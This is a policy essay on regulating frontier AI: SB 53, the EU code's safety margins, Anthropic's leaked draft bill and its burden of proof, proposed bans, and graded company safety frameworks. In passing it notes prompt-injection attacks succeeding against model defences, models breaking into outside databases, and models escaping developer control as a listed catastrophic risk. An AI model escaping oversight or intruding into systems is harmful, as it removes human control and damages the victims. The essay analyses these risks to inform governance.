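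Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. According to the official digest, which CalMatters reproduces, SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The developer must also publish a report on each new model, share its assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

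SB 53 doesn't require anyone in the state government to find any of this convincing before a release. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the approach as an answer to a dilemma: legislators who act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 leaves companies to design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and lets public bodies check it. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better laws.

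This approach deals well with undisclosed evidence and gives companies some reason to run tests, since they have to describe them, but it doesn't help with claims that no method can settle. It also depends on the state learning what goes wrong. Singer and colleagues say California still has to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and has to strengthen the organisations that could check the companies' claims.

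Other states have copied the model. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also rely on published frameworks, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same core in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts. Details such as the reporting deadline vary. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, while California normally gives them 15 days. In both states, the report comes after the incident, and the deadline doesn't start until the company notices that something has happened.

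### The EU's test before proceeding

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

The code's chapter on safety and security sets an assurance-based standard. It tells developers to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, and they commit to "only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If they haven't, they must first take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the release or reassessing the risk.

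The code also requires developers to allow for weak evidence. They must define tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, and leave a safety margin below them. The margin has to account for the limits of the tests, including the chance that testers failed to bring out a model's full abilities. Suppose the dangerous tier starts at 70 points on some test and the developer thinks its testers may have missed 15 points of ability. A model that scores 60 then fails, because its full ability could be 75. Better tests would allow a smaller margin, which gives developers a reason to reduce their uncertainty.

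But developers choose the tiers and the margin themselves, so they set much of the standard of proof they have to meet. They must justify their choices in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the office disagrees, some of the burden of proof moves to the Commission, which can demand more safeguards only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

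### Anthropic's draft bill

Congress had passed no comparable law by late 2026, though that summer's cyber incidents added pressure to act. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill came seven weeks after its discussion draft, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. The same day, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* on a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

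In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. The 37-page text does not name Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*), but a company spokesperson confirmed the draft (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*). Under the draft, outside evaluators would examine the most powerful models every 180 days. If they found an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds, they would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce.

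Commerce could then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model, at first for 45 days. Commerce would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

This is nearly the reverse of the rule that made Anthropic add safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Under the draft, Commerce would have needed to show that the danger was real and close, and Anthropic's own test results could not have shown that. The draft would give a developer without such a rule no comparable reason to add safeguards. The draft would also require frameworks and reports, much as SB 53 does.

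Two further provisions raise the government's burden. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway, since it is the reason for the case, but the wording still favours the developer.

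The standard of proof matters as much as the list of harms. Suppose a 45-day suspension would cost the developer and its customers $500 million, and the feared attack would cost $100 billion. By the rule p* = B/L, suspension is worthwhile if the chance of an attack during those 45 days is above $500 million / $100 billion, or 0.5%. If the court required Commerce to show that an attack was more likely than not, the model would stay in use even at a 5% risk, where the expected loss is $5 billion.

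Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to critics in a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to the way courts deal with urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants.

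A rule that lets officials shut down a product without giving reasons also lets them threaten a company they dislike, so Anthropic had good reason to worry about abuse. According to Politico, the export controls that shut down its Fable and Mythos models in June came out of hurried phone calls between officials and company executives.

Mowshowitz takes that danger seriously but wants the government to take a model down before the two sides argue about it. He notes that the workplace safety law Cimino relies on already lets a court issue a temporary order before the other side can respond. He also thinks workplace accidents are a poor comparison because some mistakes with AI may be permanent.

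A short initial block would address much of both concerns. In the example above, seven days would cost about $78 million. If the block lapsed unless a court extended it, officials would have to give their reasons within a week, and the developer could use that week to run the missing tests. The hard case is when nobody knows more by the seventh day than before. One side would still have to bear the burden of proof, and Congress would have to say which.

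The draft would also have blocked other ways to stop a model. Politico reported that it "explicitly prohibits" any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development or use. Cimino said the draft doesn't replace the government's national security powers or export controls, which is hard to reconcile with that wording unless another clause preserves them. Hashim says the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thinks the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

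Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised changes. Cimino's clearest commitment concerned the limits on state law, but he offered to discuss the burden of proof further.

### Waiting periods, agreed limits and bans

Amodei's essay of 30 November outlined stronger legislation, under which developers would have to assess risks, accept outside tests and admit evaluators into their offices. The government could also block risky training before a model exists. The burden of proof would remain unsettled until the rules specified what officials must show to use that power.

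One part of the outline avoids that question by requiring developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would be the same whether the evidence is good, bad or missing, so a developer couldn't avoid it by testing less or describing its results more favorably. But the rule is crude, because it would delay safe models as long as dangerous ones and let a developer continue afterward even if it had learned nothing.

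Sam Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman published a different proposal the same day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. A developer's models would have to stay below a limit unless the developer showed that its safeguards were adequate. This puts the burden of proof on the developer before the dangerous ability exists.

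The proposal depends on measuring ability well enough to set a limit on it. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into computers without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit on paper.

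"Adequate" would also have to be defined numerically. Bengio and colleagues report that for models released up to July 2025, attackers who hid instructions in a model's input got past its defences about half the time when given ten tries. If the tries are independent, each one succeeds about 6.7% of the time, and an attacker with 50 tries succeeds 97% of the time. A company with such safeguards could truthfully report either that they stop 93% of attacks or that an attacker with 50 tries nearly always gets through.

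The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, went furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. Under a ban, a developer can't get permission by producing good evidence of safety, so the two sides would argue about whether a system meets the definition. *Reason* magazine objected in November that the listed traits already fit existing AI. That month Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

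A ban makes sense if the evidence for safety is unverifiable and the possible loss is enormous, because then an application process would only invite developers to submit unconvincing arguments. It makes much less sense if the safety claims are merely untested, since a developer has little reason to pay for safety research that can't change its legal position. The bill's supporters could answer that Congress can repeal a ban, but someone would first have to do the research to justify repeal.

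### What the companies' frameworks contain

California relies on safety frameworks that companies write about themselves, and the EU code requires similar documents. Bengio and colleagues report that the number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

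The median score was 18%. Anthropic had the highest, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the 12 would have scored 54%, so companies could triple the median by copying each other. The gap was much wider for some subjects than others:

| Subject | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
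| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The last row matters most for an assurance-based standard, because a developer can't show that a risk is acceptable without saying how much risk it would accept. Every company scored below 25% on that point. Many frameworks used words like "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. Most also scored close to zero on plans to look for dangers not yet listed. The first row is more encouraging, because a company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without any scientific progress, but seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

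These gaps have legal consequences because SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. If a framework promises to pause when a model reaches a stated score, a court can check whether the company did. If it says that the company "may consider" pausing, as Stelling and colleagues found in many places, the company can release the model without violating the framework. The law is therefore easier to enforce against precise promises than vague ones. Regulators could counter this by specifying what frameworks must contain, as the EU code does with its tiers and safety margins.

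The grades have limits. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. Some of the scoring was subjective, and the main benchmark was a framework that the graders' own organisation, SaferAI, had helped to develop. A company can also be more careful than its documents suggest, and several frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since the grading. But the graders' difficulty in telling what a company had promised is still useful evidence, because a regulator who reads only the documents has the same problem.

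### Objections to licensing

Opponents of these laws often say the danger is imaginary. A leaked draft executive order from late 2025, reproduced in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, described SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophe. Singer and colleagues answer that models have since found unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. This is good evidence against the claim that nothing has happened, but weaker evidence against the claim that catastrophe is speculative. According to Politico, none of the incidents reported by October seemed to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

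The same draft order blamed a "regulatory capture strategy", in which companies frighten legislators into passing rules that suit the companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the same accusation against Amodei's November outline. The accusation has some merit, because Anthropic said when it endorsed SB 53 that the law would formalise practices that it and many rivals already followed, so Anthropic had to change little. But good companies would also have to change little under a sensible rule they already obey, so we can't tell from the accusation alone whether a rule is sensible or the result of regulatory capture.

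The October draft suggests that a different kind of capture is more likely. A company that helps write the rules can ask that the government face a high burden of proof and that its own evaluator be a friendly one. Under the draft, evaluators would certify their own competence, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". If each of five firms had an independent 50% chance of objecting to a doubtful model, there would be a 97% chance that at least one would approve it. A developer that could guess which one would approve could hire that firm and would probably pass.

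The remedy is stricter licensing, at least of the evaluators. The FRONTIER Act sets standards for them. According to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have had licensed auditors judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate, as well as whether the developer had followed its own framework. A government agency could also assign an evaluator to each developer, which would remove the evaluator's incentive to please the developer.

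Small companies have a stronger complaint, because an annual assessment that costs $5 million takes 1% of revenue at a company with $500 million and 10% at one with $50 million. Strict rules could therefore protect the large companies that helped to write them. Legislators have mostly responded by exempting small companies. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic praised the law for focusing on large companies. This approach answers the complaint about cost, but it relies on revenue as a guide to danger. A small company with a capable model could do as much harm as a large one, and would have less money to compensate the victims.

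Regulators may also lack the skill to judge the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a plan for federal rules published by OpenAI in June was far more detailed about overriding state laws than about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing. It concluded that most of what would make such a system work "has yet to be built".

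One reply is to start with disclosure, as California did, and let officials learn from what they receive. Governments can also hire experts, though they have to compete for them. One of the people who wrote *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic. Placing the burden of proof on developers also reduces the expertise officials need, because finding a flaw in someone else's argument is easier than proving a danger from outside. British offshore inspectors worked this way. Anthropic's draft would do the opposite and give the decision to a judge, who would know less about AI than Commerce or the evaluators and would not have to defer to either.

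The Center for American Progress argues that the government's actions, including the export controls on Anthropic's models, together amount to a licensing system, although no single action created one. It disputes the assumption, sometimes made by opponents of licensing, that without a law there would be no licensing. If the Center is right, developers already need the government's tolerance to sell their strongest models, which strengthens the Cato Institute's point that even formal licensing would be better than this informal system.
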